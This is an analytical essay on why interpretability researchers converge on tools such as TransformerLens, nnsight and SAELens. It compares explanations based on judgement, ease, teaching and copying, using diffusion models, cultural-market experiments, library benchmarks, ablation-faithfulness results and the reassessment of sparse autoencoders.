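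Shalizi and Thomas prove that an observer with data on ties and behaviour can't separate influence from this kind of hidden similarity without strong assumptions. The observer can separate them by measuring all the traits that affect the behaviour, or all those that affect who forms ties with whom. They discuss an unusually careful study of an online service, which matched people on 46 recorded characteristics before comparing those whose contacts had adopted the service with those whose contacts had not. Even with that matching, the effect of an unrecorded characteristic could have looked like influence.

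One-sided ties don't solve the problem either. If Ben names Ana as an important contact but she doesn't name him, influence should run mainly from her to him, so it looks like evidence of influence when her choices predict his better than his predict hers. But Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes a second source of confusion: people with ties also tend to share surroundings. Two collaborators may share a computing cluster, a supervisor and a deadline. The paper also warns that detailed data on everything that brings people together would be very expensive to collect.

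Copying can also be mistaken for shared judgement. If similar people cluster together and copy each other, a trait can predict a choice without causing it. If a survey found that the most careful researchers preferred nnsight, they may have judged it to be better, or one of them may have happened to pick it and the others, who mostly know each other, followed.

One partial remedy is to find a researcher whose interests are as close to Ben's as Ana's are, but whom he has never met or read. If Ben's use of a library follows Ana's more closely than it follows this researcher's, the difference would be a rough measure of Ana's influence. Interpretability is a small field, though, so it could be hard to find two people with the same interests who have never come across each other's code.

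### What an adoption curve can rule out

The economist Peyton Young took a different approach that needs only the total number of users over time. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2009) shows that some ways an innovation can spread leave what he calls a "footprint" on the adoption curve, even when people differ in ways the observer doesn't know about.

| How the tool spreads | What makes someone adopt it | Start of the curve | After half have adopted |
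|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Contact with a user | Adoption can speed up, within a limit | Adoption always slows down |
| Conformity | Enough others already use it | Adoption slows down, or speeds up faster than exponentially | Adoption can still speed up |
| Learning | Enough good results among users | Adoption always slows down at first | Adoption can still speed up |

If a library spreads by contagion, its growth has to slow after half of researchers use it, because contagion depends on meetings between users and non-users. If a share p of researchers use the library, the number of such meetings is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.16 when 20% use it, 0.25 at 50% and 0.21 at 70%. Differences between people strengthen the slowdown, since those who are easiest to reach adopt early. If growth speeds up between 60% and 70%, something besides simple contact must be contributing to it.

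In the conformity model, each person adopts once the share of others who have adopted reaches that person's threshold. People with low thresholds adopt first, and they may raise the share enough to bring in a larger group, which then brings in a still larger one. Adoption can also stop permanently partway if the share falls just short of the next person's threshold.

In the learning model, people adopt a tool when evidence from earlier users convinces them that it is worth using. Suppose a researcher thinks a new library would save 3 hours a month and that using it would take 5. The researcher gives this estimate of the savings about as much weight as ten reports from users. In fact the library saves 7 hours. After ten new reports averaging 7, the estimate rises to (10 × 3 + 10 × 7) / 20 = 5, and the researcher is ready to adopt. Growth slows at first because the optimists who need no evidence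 have soon all adopted, and there are still few users for anyone else to learn from.

A curve with this shape would not establish that researchers converged by judgement. The same curve would appear whether they learned that the library's methods are accurate or, as in the example, only that it saves time.

Young cautions that the comparison cannot identify the cause or replace data on individuals. In one of his graphs, a contagion curve nearly matches a curve that no contagion model can produce, and only the detailed pattern of acceleration separates them. The models also assume that the spread is driven from within. If something outside changes, such as a falling price, almost any curve is possible. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, likewise found that the usual pattern of adoption is consistent both with people learning from one another and with people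 simply having different thresholds for adopting.

The timing of adoption can also be misleading. Farmers who tried hybrid corn saw the results once a year, so a whole season's evidence arrived at once and adoption could speed up from the start. Conference deadlines could have a similar effect on research software.

The data on interpretability libraries are probably too poor to tell the causes apart by their adoption curves. Download counts are rough, and nobody knows how many people might eventually use a library, so nobody can say when half of them had adopted it. At best, a good adoption curve might one day rule out one of the causes.

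### One market run eight times

Nobody can rerun history to check whether another library would have become standard if a few early users had chosen differently. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this problem by running several copies of a small artificial market at once.

The researchers built a website offering 48 songs by bands almost nobody had heard of. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it for free. The researchers randomly assigned 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, to one of two conditions. People in the independent condition saw only the names of the bands and songs, while those in the social influence condition also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

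The people who could see download counts were divided again, at random, into eight "worlds". Each world started with no downloads, and its members saw only the choices of others in the same world. Each of the two experiments had about 700 people per world and about 1,400 in the independent condition. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top.

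In all eight worlds of each experiment, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people choosing independently. A song's share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

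In the experiment by Salganik and colleagues, equally large groups of similar people settled on different songs in different worlds. The researchers point out that an observer inside one world would have been misled, because the more people knew about each other's choices, the more they seemed to agree about which songs were good. Success would therefore have looked predictable afterwards.

In the second experiment, a song at the top of a column was easier to find as well as more obviously popular, so some of the stronger effect may have come from position alone. Likewise, a library that comes first in a web search may gain some of its users from its position alone.

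In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 people took part in a similar music market, and the researchers showed some of them false download counts that reversed the true order of popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, so an early lead can help even when it was not earned.

The experiment used people's independent choices to measure the quality of songs. This works better for songs than for research software, because a listener can't be wrong about liking a song, whereas researchers choosing a library independently could all prefer the one with the worse methods. The participants also couldn't talk to each other or come back for a second try, while researchers use a library for months and discuss it with each other.

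A teacher with enough students could adapt the design by giving several classes the same two libraries and documentation, and showing some of the classes a running count of what their own members had chosen. If the classes that saw the count settled on different libraries, copying would be the likely reason. To test judgement, the teacher would also have to vary the evidence, for instance by giving half the classes a report that one library's patching function was faulty. Students who choose on the evidence should respond to the report whatever their classmates choose.

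### What each cause predicts

Nobody can rerun the last four years of interpretability research, so an observer has to look for events that would affect only one cause of convergence. The table lists seven kinds of observation. "Ease and compatibility" covers the effort of using a tool, the difficulty of leaving it, and the benefit of sharing code. A null control means running a method where there is nothing to find, as in the brain-imaging study that looked for task-related activity in people who were doing no task.

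| Observation | Judgement of correctness | Ease and compatibility | Teaching and defaults | Copying | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a method after someone publishes a fault in it | Falls soon, first among people able to check the evidence | Falls slowly, first in new projects | Falls when courses or presets change | Falls soon among newcomers who copied for information; late and suddenly among people who want to fit in | Developers repair the fault, so nobody needs to leave |
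| Use after a tool becomes easier but no more accurate | Changes little | Rises soon, most among people who found it too hard before | Changes little until tutorials include it | Rises only once others have visibly adopted it | Accuracy improves at the same time |
| Operations chosen by groups with no shared code, teachers or funders | The same, if the evidence is similar | Different, unless one operation is easiest everywhere | Different | Different | An unnoticed common ancestor |
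| Who stays once a rival is equally easy | People whose tests favour the old tool | People whose collaborators stay | People who learned only the old tool | Almost everyone, until respected users leave | Some people are just slow to move |
| Cross-library checks and null controls | Some users run them, and bad results change what others use | Rare, unless they take little time | Common only where teachers require them | Rare, because people rely on others' use | People run checks without publishing them |
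| Changes to settings | Vary with the task, for reasons based on evidence | Made for speed or to match old results | Rare | Follow a well-known paper | The preset may be right for most tasks |
| Experts compared with novices | Differ at first, then novices move towards experts | Differ in line with how much old code they have | Differ in line with where and when they trained | Make the same choices | Experts work on different problems |

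Most of these observations, such as falling use after a published fault, rule out some causes but not others. Manski distinguishes people who imitate others because they think the others know something from people who imitate because they prefer to act alike. In his example, the crack cocaine epidemic of the 1980s, some young people may have tried the drug because their friends seemed to enjoy it, and others because it carried less stigma once many people used it. A campaign about the drug's long-term effects could have changed the minds of the first group, but it would not have affected the stigma.

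A published fault in a library should affect researchers who chose it because they trusted other users' knowledge, but not those who only wanted code their colleagues could run. If use falls quickly, compatibility and conformity can't have been the whole explanation. Both newcomers in an information cascade and researchers who weigh the evidence themselves would leave quickly, but comparing faults of different seriousness helps tell them apart. A cascade can collapse after one modest result, whereas researchers who judge for themselves should respond in proportion to the strength of the evidence.

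Agreement between separate groups is the nearest thing to Salganik and colleagues' parallel worlds. If three groups with no contact all settled on the same operation, a tutorial or an early leader would be an unlikely explanation. But the groups must really be separate, and the influence of Anthropic's Garcon on later interpretability libraries weakens the comparison. Separate groups could also agree because the operation is the easiest to program. Setting an attention head's output to zero takes one line in any framework, so its use by several groups is weak evidence of shared judgement. The evidence would be stronger if they all adopted something laborious, such as averaging over many carefully matched inputs, because zeroing had given them misleading results.

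People who stay with an old library may simply not have got round to changing. Young models pure delay, in which people act on a decision at random times, and shows that such a process can only slow down. Departures that start quickly and then tail off could therefore be due to delay alone. If departures keep speeding up, something more must be involved, such as new evidence or the sight of other people leaving.

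When experts and novices choose the same software, the cause is also unclear, because the novices may be copying experts who tested it. A more useful study would follow the same people for several years to see whether those who trained on different courses come to agree.

### When a research tool suddenly gets cheaper

To find out how much ease of use matters, an observer needs a tool that becomes easier to use for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The closest well-studied case is probably Microsoft's Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for video games that went on sale on 4 November 2010 for $150.

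Computer scientists who study motion had been using 3D cameras that cost between $10,000 and $20,000, and had to write a lot of code to clean up the images and trace movement. Microsoft's Kinect did much of this automatically. Microsoft had not meant it for research and at first tried to stop people from modifying it, but within a week a Spanish student, Héctor Martín, had won a prize for free software that let other machines read its data. Researchers had no reason to expect any of this, so they can't have arranged their earlier work around it.

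*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) compared researchers' output in the four years before and after the launch. It matched these researchers with others who had similar records beforehand, so that changes affecting everyone would cancel out. Researchers who had already worked on motion sensing published 9% more papers than their matches, and those who entered the area only after the launch published 65% more. The newcomers' output rose from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while their matches' output fell from 1.09 to 1.02.

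This is roughly the pattern we would expect if ease is the cause, since the change was largest among people whom the cost had kept out. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, an earlier study by Teodoridis, found that specialists from other areas came in by collaborating with generalists, who have broader knowledge. So a cheaper tool can change who does the research as well as how much of it gets done.

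The 65% needs some caution because Furman and Teodoridis defined the newcomers as people who started publishing on motion sensing after the launch, and anyone who takes up a new subject may be having a productive few years anyway. Matching on earlier records can't rule this out. The newcomers also published more on other subjects. Furman and Teodoridis take this as a wider benefit of the technology, but it would equally fit a group of people who were becoming more productive anyway.

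A bigger problem here is that the Kinect was also a better instrument. It gave sharper 3D images than the earlier cameras and followed movement more accurately in most lighting, although it did badly in bright sunlight. Price, programming effort and quality all changed on the same day, so a researcher might have bought a Kinect because of its price or because they had compared the images and judged the Kinect's to be better.

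TransformerLens 3.0 combined changes in the same way. It made many more models available and also replaced rewritten copies with the original models. One way to separate the effects of these changes is to compare users who benefited from only one of them. Researchers studying GPT-2 small already had access to it, so they gained little from the wider coverage, while those studying a newly supported model mainly gained access. If use grew only among the second group, ease would be the better explanation.

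Some changes come closer to affecting only how easy a tool is to use. nnterp gave nnsight users uniform names while leaving the model's own computation in place, though it also added some checks. A new AI coding assistant that wrote nnsight code more reliably would be a better test, because nnsight's methods would stay the same. If researchers took up nnsight in the months after the assistant appeared, and no new evidence about accuracy had come out, it would be hard to explain their choice by shared judgement.

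### Asking people why they chose

Manski describes economists as deeply sceptical of asking people for their reasons, though asking researchers might seem simpler than observing what they choose. Economists learn early in their careers to believe what people do, not what they say, because survey respondents have little incentive to be careful or honest.

The researchers in the music experiment had more bands than they could use, so before choosing the final list of songs, they asked participants about three of the leftover bands and an invented one, Peter on Fire. About 14% of participants said they had heard of Peter on Fire, and another 2% said they knew it pretty well. Two of the three real bands scored slightly lower.

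Researchers may well claim to have considered a method's accuracy because that is the respectable answer, just as people may claim to know a band to seem well informed. Most would probably believe what they said. Someone who learned a library on a course can later read a validation study, find it convincing, and remember it as the reason for the choice. The reasons given in a methods section can be unreliable too. "We used mean ablation because zero ablation gives the model unfamiliar inputs" is a good reason, but the writer may have copied it from another paper along with the code.

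Manski thinks the sceptics go too far. He found little evidence to support their hostility, and found that people give coherent and useful answers when asked to state their expectations as probabilities. In the music experiment, participants' ratings also agreed well with what they downloaded. They seem to have been reliable about whether they liked a song they had just heard, but not about whether they knew a band.

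Researchers' stated reasons for using a method are most useful when they lead to a prediction that can fail. A survey could ask researchers what result would make them stop using a method, and how likely they would be to stop within six months of seeing it. If such a result later appeared, anyone could compare their answers with what they did. A researcher who named the result in advance and then abandoned the method would be a much better example of judgement than one who explained the change only afterwards.

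The same applies to settings. If researchers give a reason for departing from a default, that reason should also predict when they go back to it. Someone who avoids zero ablation because it gives the model unfamiliar inputs should avoid it on other models with the same problem, even if it is the default in the next library they use.

### Repairs that hide the evidence

Open-source software raises a difficulty that songs and cameras don't, because maintainers can often fix a fault within days of someone finding it. Users then have no reason to leave, so the library keeps its share whether they had studied the fault or never heard of it. Brain imaging after 2016 is an example, since developers changed the software and researchers also changed their habits.

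Steady use of a tool after a fault is repaired isn't evidence against its users' judgement, but other behaviour could show whether they cared about the fault. Researchers who did would probably upgrade sooner than they do after an ordinary release, and some would rerun old analyses and correct published results. Download records that list version numbers could show the faster upgrades, provided automatic upgrades are excluded. Corrections are rarer and harder to find, but they are much better evidence, because few researchers would rerun a finished analysis for convenience.

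Tracking individual methods or functions is more informative than tracking whole libraries. Suppose a library has 1,000 users, of whom 300 ablate components by setting them to zero. A convincing paper then shows that this often gives misleading results, and 240 of the 300 start using averages instead. They can do this without changing libraries, so the library still has 1,000 users and its downloads look the same, but the use of zero ablation has fallen by 80%.

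Following a method across several libraries is better still. If activation patching itself had a fault, people should use it less in TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene alike. If the fault were in one library's patching code, only that library's users would need to respond. If use of the method fell only in a library used by a course that had just rewritten its exercises, the course would be the likely cause.

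None of this is easy to measure. Old notebooks stay online for years, so only new code should count. The total number of ablation experiments may also change as the field moves to other questions, so the share of new ablation experiments that use zeros is a better measure than the number. Because many researchers write an ablation directly as a hook, which leaves no function name to search for, somebody has to read the code to see what it does. Coding agents could probably do most of the reading, with a person checking a sample.

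### How far the odds should move

A change inside a library can be much stronger evidence of why people use it than its market share. The following calculation illustrates this with invented probabilities. Suppose two explanations for a library's popularity start out equally likely. One is judgement, where users follow the evidence on whether methods are correct. The other is convenience, where they use whatever is easy, familiar or common.

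The observer first learns that the library has kept its share for another year, which is likely under either explanation, say 80% under judgement and 90% under convenience. The observer then learns that someone published a report of a serious fault in one of the library's functions that year, and that most users of the function soon stopped using it, although it was still available and the default. Among libraries that keep their share, this might happen 60% of the time under judgement and 10% under convenience.

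| What the observer learns | Probability under judgement | Probability under convenience | Odds of judgement to convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 1 to 1 |
| The library keeps its share | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 to 1 |
| Users also abandon the faulty function | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.3 to 1 |

Each new figure in the last column is the previous odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. The steady share lowers the probability of judgement only slightly, from 50% to 47%, while the abandoned function raises it to 84%.

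If users had ignored the fault, which has a probability of 40% under judgement and 90% under convenience, the odds of judgement would have fallen to about 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 28%. The function is a fair test because either result would have changed the observer's estimate.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 10%. Suppose the developers had responded to the fault by changing the default, so that anyone who upgraded stopped using the function without deciding to. Perhaps 50% of users would then abandon it even if convenience explained their use of it. The odds would be only 1.07 to 1, close to where they started. A famous researcher's public advice to avoid the function would have a similar effect, because people who copy others would follow it.

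Odds of 5.3 to 1 would still concern only how users behave now. Researchers who adopted the library because of a course could later have become good judges of its methods, and they would then abandon a faulty function as readily as anyone. To learn why they adopted the library, the observer would need evidence from that time, such as what they had read and which alternatives they had tried.

The dates also need checking. If most users had stopped calling the function before the developers changed the default, 10% would be a reasonable guess for convenience. If they stopped in the week after the new release, 50% would be closer, even if use fell by the same amount.

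## What the record in interpretability shows

Nobody has published the week-by-week data needed to check dates. But researchers have measured how fast the libraries run, reported faults in them, repeated old experiments on new software and, in one case, cut back a line of work after bad results. Although they did most of this for other purposes, each case is evidence for some causes of convergence over others.

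### Speed and reach

Speed is probably not why TransformerLens became popular. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed it against nnsight, pyvene and an older set of utilities called baukit, running a batch of 32 prompts from the "Mary and John" task through each library on a machine with four high-end GPUs.

| Library | Loading Llama 3.1 8B (seconds) | Patching Llama 3.1 8B (seconds) | Loading GPT-2 XL (seconds) | Patching GPT-2 XL (seconds) |
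|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.332 | 9.0 | 0.205 |
| nnsight | 6.0 | 0.335 | 3.5 | 0.073 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.348 | 3.1 | 0.074 |
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.352 | 3.1 | 0.073 |

TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the Llama model, against 4.5 to 6 for the others, probably because it first converted the weights to a standard format. Patching times on that model were nearly the same. Someone who loads a model once and then experiments for hours will hardly notice 15 seconds, so the slower loading probably drove few people away. The gap may also have shrunk, since version 3.0 leaves the weights unprocessed by default.

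Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues concluded that researchers with their own machines should choose a library mainly by its usability, its features and its fit with their existing work. They did not list accuracy as a criterion. Because this is advice from one library's developers, it is only weak evidence of how researchers actually choose, but it supports the view that they choose for ease.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also looked at which models researchers study. They took 184 papers from an existing review of the field and recorded the MMLU score of the largest open model in each. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although much better open models had become available. The team infers that a shortage of capable models can't fully explain this, and that engineering and infrastructure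 barriers may play a part. They say that just running a 530-billion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines.

This fits the idea that people study what they can easily run, but there are also good scientific reasons to use a small model. Someone testing a new method may choose GPT-2 small so they can check the method against earlier results, and someone who has just finished a course will already have working code for it. The survey did not record why researchers chose their models or which library they used, and the team was building a service to remove the barriers it described. The 60.6% figure is moderate evidence that ease of use affects which models people study, but weak evidence about their choice of library.

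*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European trial that gave 16 researchers free use of a shared cluster through nnsight for about six weeks. Participants rated onboarding and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. They often judged nnsight better than alternatives such as TransformerLens, mainly because it ran experiments remotely and fitted into their existing PyTorch work.

The organisers had picked people who needed heavy computing, so a preference for remote execution is expected. But Sawant and Krejčí recommend a different library, TransformerLens, for similar reasons: detailed access to activations, quick testing of hypotheses and modest hardware needs. None of these reasons concerns whether the methods are correct. This is fairly good evidence that ease of use is one cause of researchers' choices. It doesn't show that they ignore accuracy, because someone who believes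 every library returns the same numbers can sensibly choose by convenience.

### Fidelity to the original model

That belief is mostly right, but there have been exceptions. Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned a tuple containing the activations, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to extract them. In version 4.54 the layers returned the activations directly, so the same `output[0]` selected only the activations for the first prompt in the batch.

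A researcher might have written `output[0][:, -1]` to get the activation at the last token of every prompt. Under version 4.54, the same expression gives the last number in the activation at every token of the first prompt. Python raises no error, so the experiment can continue with the wrong values.

Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but doesn't say how many. nnterp's tests caught it on the first day because they check the shapes of a model's activations whenever a user loads one. They protected users who had installed nnterp only for its uniform names just as well as those who had read the test code. So although the episode is good evidence that nnterp's developer cared about correctness, it is almost no evidence of why users chose it.

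The change to Hugging Face's layers could have tested what nnsight's users cared about. TransformerLens ran its own copies of the models at the time, so the change should not have affected it in this way. If nnsight's users had cared most about fidelity, some of them might have moved back to TransformerLens for a while. Nobody seems to have published monthly figures that would show whether they did.

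TransformerLens had errors of a different kind, which its developers report in *Special Cases*. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer sends a token to only a few of its subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks receive the token, and the error then grows. When the developers ran Mixtral with 16-bit numbers, the differences between its logits and the original's had a standard deviation of about 0.002.

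An error of that size would hardly matter to a result like the logit difference of 3.484 in the "Mary and John" experiment, although that result came from another model. The developers suggest using more precise numbers or skipping the weight processing, and the new loading function in version 3.0 skips it by default. Here too, the maintainers responded to evidence about accuracy, which suggests they were exercising judgement. Other users who adopt the new function get the change whether or not they know about the error, so they seem to be following a default.

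### What an ablation measures

Researchers can be unsure what their experiment means even when their library reproduces a model perfectly. The best-documented example is the test of a circuit's faithfulness, in which researchers ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues found that their circuit for the "Mary and John" task preserved 87% of the difference between the two names' logits.

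*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured the same circuit in several other reasonable ways. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Taking replacement values from another prompt, instead of an average over many prompts, lowered the score. So did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit's output favored the wrong name.

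The circuit's score even depended on whether the researcher averaged across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if the researcher first calculates a percentage for each prompt, the results are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit too.

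Miller and colleagues also showed that two different circuits can both be correct, depending on the type of ablation. They tested a tiny transformer that another program had built to calculate what share of the letters so far were x's. One of its connections carried only information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, so it can be left out. Once they matched the expected answer to the type of ablation, all three automatic search methods they tried found the circuit perfectly.

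Miller and colleagues also compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. If a library's defaults or a famous paper had determined how people ran ablations, the procedures should have been more alike. At least one of the seven studies is older than TransformerLens, but the variety is still evidence against defaults and copying as the main influences on this part of the work. It is equally strong evidence that researchers had not reached a shared judgement about the right procedure, even though they had already converged on software.

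Patching has a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) describes a case that Makelov and colleagues found in 2024, in which patching along one direction in an activation changed the model's answer. The direction had two parts, one that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and another that affected the output but was normally dormant. Patching passed the signal from the first part to the second, along a route the model didn't ordinarily use. A year after that finding, activation patching was still among the most used methods in the European trial. Its users weren't necessarily ignoring the warning, which applies to patching along a chosen direction, because they may have patched whole activations.

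The 2024 results predate the common tests that researchers have since built. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observed that circuit metrics were still "largely not standardized" and proposed a benchmark with fixed tasks, models and replacement prompts. They also split faithfulness into two measures, because earlier papers had used the word for two different goals. One measures how well a circuit does the task, and the other measures how far its behaviour is from the full model's, in either direction. A head that pushes against the right answer lowers the first score, but a circuit may need it to match the full model. Both measures cover many circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them.

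Testing each connection by patching it exactly is slow, so many researchers estimate the effects from gradients instead. On the second measure, where zero is best, exact patching scored 0.02 for the "Mary and John" task on GPT-2 small but a surprising 0.49 on Qwen 2.5, where the best estimate scored 0.01 and random circuits 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The slow method limited them to fewer examples, and testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

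MIB established how the methods rank under one set of conventions, but not which kind of ablation is right. Circuits found with replacement prompts scored better than circuits found with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also used replacement prompts to score the circuits.

Practice has changed at least among people who develop methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on MIB, in which teams submitted methods to be scored on common measures. Combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable. The teams' participation is fairly strong evidence of judgement in that group, since they agreed to a test that could show their methods to be worse. It doesn't explain their choice of library. Several of MIB's creators also work on nnsight, but the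 benchmark compares methods rather than libraries. Nobody seems to have counted how many ordinary circuit studies now use MIB's measures.

### Old experiments on new software

Bayat Makou and colleagues came closest to checking a result across libraries. In 2026 they repeated Wang and colleagues' study through nnterp and nnsight, and recovered the three name-mover heads but only part of the result for the S-inhibition heads. Ablating the name movers together didn't show that they were necessary. Other results matched more closely. The two strongest effects against the right answer came from the same two heads that Wang and colleagues had found working against it. In a test of whether the name movers copy names, the tested names ranked among the top five outputs in 96% to 100% of cases, compared with 100% in the original.

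They also repeated part of a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark on how a Llama 2 model represents truth. The method subtracts the model's average activation over false statements from its average over true ones. Adding the resulting direction to the activations for a false statement should make the model more likely to label it true. An effect of 1 means the change closes the whole gap between how the model normally treats true and false statements.

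| Intervention | Marks and Tegmark | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Subtract it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

This is good evidence that nnsight and nnterp work as their users expect, and that the finding was not an artifact of one team's code. Agreement was looser when Bayat Makou and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones. Across 24 accuracy figures, their results differed from the original study's by up to 10.5 percentage points. They did not run the same scripts in two libraries, so neither that difference nor the missing S-inhibition effect can be attributed to the software.

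The replication does little to explain why anyone adopted nnsight, which was already popular. A team that wanted to demonstrate a new tool produced it three years after Wang and colleagues' paper. If users commonly chose libraries by how well they reproduced known results, such checks would probably have appeared sooner and more often. Their rarity is weak evidence that users choose libraries because they are easy to use or because others use them, although researchers may run checks that they never publish.

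### Sparse autoencoders after the bad news

The clearest case of researchers changing their minds concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described a test of whether SAEs were useful for detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the detector's training data. They hoped that a detector built from a few SAE features would ignore irrelevant details and so work better on new disguises.

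The detector built from a single feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. An ordinary linear probe, trained directly on the model's activations, was nearly perfect on both. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when the team trained it on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests the SAE had lost relevant information.

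The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in it. They still considered SAEs useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and had used them to find flaws in their training data. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a larger collection of SAEs, which is consistent with keeping them as a tool.

This is strong evidence of judgement. The team, which included TransformerLens creator Neel Nanda, had released the first Gemma Scope collection and so had already put a lot of work into SAEs. It chose a test that SAEs could have passed, and changed its plans when they failed. However, the test measured whether SAEs are useful, and a method can describe a model correctly without being the best way to build a detector.

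Sam Marks made much the same objection in a discussion of the post. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce detectors that generalise better than ordinary probes, so the experiment didn't test whether SAEs represent concepts cleanly or completely. A fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones the detector may rely on. A member of the DeepMind team replied that this experiment was not the only reason for the change of mind. Several other practical attempts had failed, SAEs had shown various technical flaws, and most of the successes seemed niche or contrived. Marks accepted that many of these were reasonable evidence but thought some should lower people's hopes for interpretability in general.

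Other studies had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple alternatives matched SAEs at spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong alternative, although "we really wanted SAEs to win". Their team included Nanda and Rajamanoharan, so the study was not fully independent of the DeepMind result. MIB tested whether changing a few selected SAE features altered a model's answer as predicted. For one variable in Gemma 2, the average success rate across layers was 70% with SAE features and 82% with the model's own neurons.

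In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a type of null control rare in this field. They held part of each sparse autoencoder (SAE) at or near random values, trained the rest, and compared the result with a fully trained SAE.

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
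| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If an SAE with random parts scores this well, a high score isn't enough to show that training has discovered the model's real features. But the comparison favors the random versions slightly more than it appears to. In one of them, training could move each feature's direction until its cosine similarity to the random starting point fell to 0.8. Up to 36% of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²) could therefore come from training, so this version could still learn a good deal.

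Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common, but the researchers had set it to keep 20 features, the true average per input. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of features it kept rose from 20 to 50.

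None of this seems to have reduced the use of SAELens. Its downloads grew from 2,577 a month in mid-2024 to about 16,800 a month in spring 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*. A year later, DepScope listed 18,241 downloads for a single week, which is about 79,000 a month, or nearly five times as many. Some of that increase may be automatic, because scripts and mirrors download every new version, and SAELens went from 132 published versions to 239 in the same period. The two websites may also count downloads differently.

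Researchers also kept publishing on SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, of which 18 were from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026 up to mid-October. They warn that these counts describe the studies they selected and shouldn't be read as a growth curve. Studies mainly about SAE design fell from 12 of 53 in 2025 to 10 of 66 in 2026, while studies of speech, images and other media rose from 1 to 11. Smith and colleagues had urged researchers to spend less effort on small improvements to SAE design. The shift fits that advice, but with numbers this small it could easily be chance.

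The continued growth of SAELens is evidence against the theory that people used SAEs mainly because they trusted other people's judgement of them. Such a cascade should be fragile. If newcomers had been relying on respected teams, SAELens should have stalled when one of those teams publicly reversed its view. Convenience and teaching explain the growth more easily, since SAELens stayed easy to install and courses still covered SAEs. The new users' own judgement also explains it, if they wanted SAEs for the exploratory work that even the critics recommended. The SAE record is therefore strong evidence of judgement in a few teams that ran their own tests, moderate evidence against a simple cascade, and weak evidence about everyone else.

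### A proposed measurement

Most of these cases are better evidence about the people who build and test tools than about ordinary users. The change of default in TransformerLens 3.0 offers an easy way to learn about those users. Researchers could take projects that have moved to version 3's new way of loading models and count how many restore the old weight processing, and how many of those give a reason.

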